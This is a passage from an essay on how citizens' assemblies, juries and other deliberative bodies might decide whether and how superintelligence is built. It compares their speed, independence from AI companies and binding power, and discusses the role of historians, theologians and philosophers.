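The evidence that assemblies can set such aims is weaker than Xiyue implies. Xiyue's example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals. The target came from outside the convention, so the members decided how to share the burden of reaching it. In Evans's terms, they had a thoughtful debate about means. An assembly that had to choose the aim itself, and could reject it, would have a harder task.

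Xiyue wants an assembly to set limits before an emergency, and these could be quite specific. Members might let officials cut the power to a data centre if its operators lost control of a model, but require the legislature to vote within 30 days on whether to restore the power. Officials could then act within minutes without making up their own powers.

Review after the fact works well for ordinary technologies because regulators can learn from a scandal. For superintelligence, review would have to come before each major step, because there might be no one left to enforce a later finding that a company had acted improperly. The witness that Landemore and Tang describe would suit this earlier review, with a hearing held before a company trains a much more capable model.

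*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel citizen juries on safety, the economy, rights and the global commons, with a "meta-jury" to resolve conflicts between them. Dividing the work this way could save time, but whether to build superintelligence falls under all four subjects. The economic jury might assume that superintelligence is coming and plan for unemployment while the safety jury was still deciding whether to allow it. The meta-jury should therefore meet first. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council, in response to documents such as the one that guides Claude. The council would give the public a worthwhile say in how models behave, but it wouldn't settle whether to build a more powerful one.

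### Speed, independence and the power to bind

| Design | Speed | Who takes part | Dependence on AI companies | Danger of biased AI summaries | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot consultation | Months | Huge numbers, but only chatbot users | Very high | High | None |
| Online deliberation | Somewhat slower | Depends on recruitment | High if companies supply the facilitators | Moderate, since people can correct the text | None |
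| National assemblies, referendums and a global assembly | Years | Potentially a cross-section of humanity | Low | Low if people write the text | Whatever governments grant |
| Assembly as witness | Must be ready before a slowdown | Meant to mirror humanity | Low, except for access to their systems | Low | None, though its reports could trigger a treaty's penalties |
| Permanent Global Citizens' Assembly | Already founded, but new to AI | Citizens of many countries | Companies would help to design it | Depends on its tools | Depends on "docking" |
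| AI stand-ins | Very fast once the system exists | Anyone an agent can interview | Very high | High | None |

The faster designs depend most on AI companies, but a public body could reduce this dependence by running its own model. Tang describes how a Taiwanese assembly used TAIDE, a publicly developed model, to combine proposals from 44 discussion rooms into one package. Eighty-five per cent of the members agreed with the package and the rest could accept it. A public model would still have biases, and in a less democratic country the government could choose them, but no company would be summarising opinions about its own survival.

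Landemore compares the force of a global AI constitution to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research, favourable supplies of chips and some diplomatic credibility. This might work on a small country that buys its chips abroad, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. Decades may also be too long to wait if Hassabis is right about when AGI will arrive. Landemore concedes that governments violate the Declaration every day. After each violation, other countries can protest and the victims' families can sue, but a single country's violation of a ban on superintelligence could do irreversible harm.

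A national assembly could get real power sooner than a global one. If the legislature had promised in advance to vote on the assembly's verdict, it could turn a verdict against building superintelligence into law within months. If American and Chinese assemblies both reached that verdict, their governments would have a basis for negotiation. This approach would leave out most of the world at first, but it would not require waiting for a global institution that no major power has agreed to obey.

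### The place for scholars

None of these designs includes much about historians, theologians or philosophers, although political theorists and participation experts drew up most of them. In the chatbot consultation, scholars would be useful for wording the questions and checking the summaries. Survey researchers know how much the alternatives offered in a question can change which answer wins a majority, and an anthropologist who speaks Yoruba could notice when a summary has turned a religious objection into a technical one. Scholars would have even less to do with stand-ins, because each agent gets its information from its owner and its model, and nobody has to hear a witness.

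Assemblies have far more room for non-technical disciplines. Members could question a historian about who gained from earlier technologies and when, a theologian about whether some things are wrong to create, and a philosopher about whether future people count. Political scientists and historians of arms control could tell a witness assembly how states have cheated on agreements and how inspectors caught them. These experts would be useful only if they appeared alongside the computer scientists while members were forming their views, instead of commenting on a finished draft.

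Scholars of deliberation also have a professional interest in these proposals. Bioethicists gained jobs and influence when American commissions took over the debate on genetic engineering, and people who design assemblies would gain both from a worldwide programme of assemblies. They would then have reason to avoid asking whether superintelligence should be built if the question was so divisive that companies might withdraw their tools or governments might withdraw their money. Funders could reduce that temptation by writing the question into the contract, with "do not build it" among the permitted answers.
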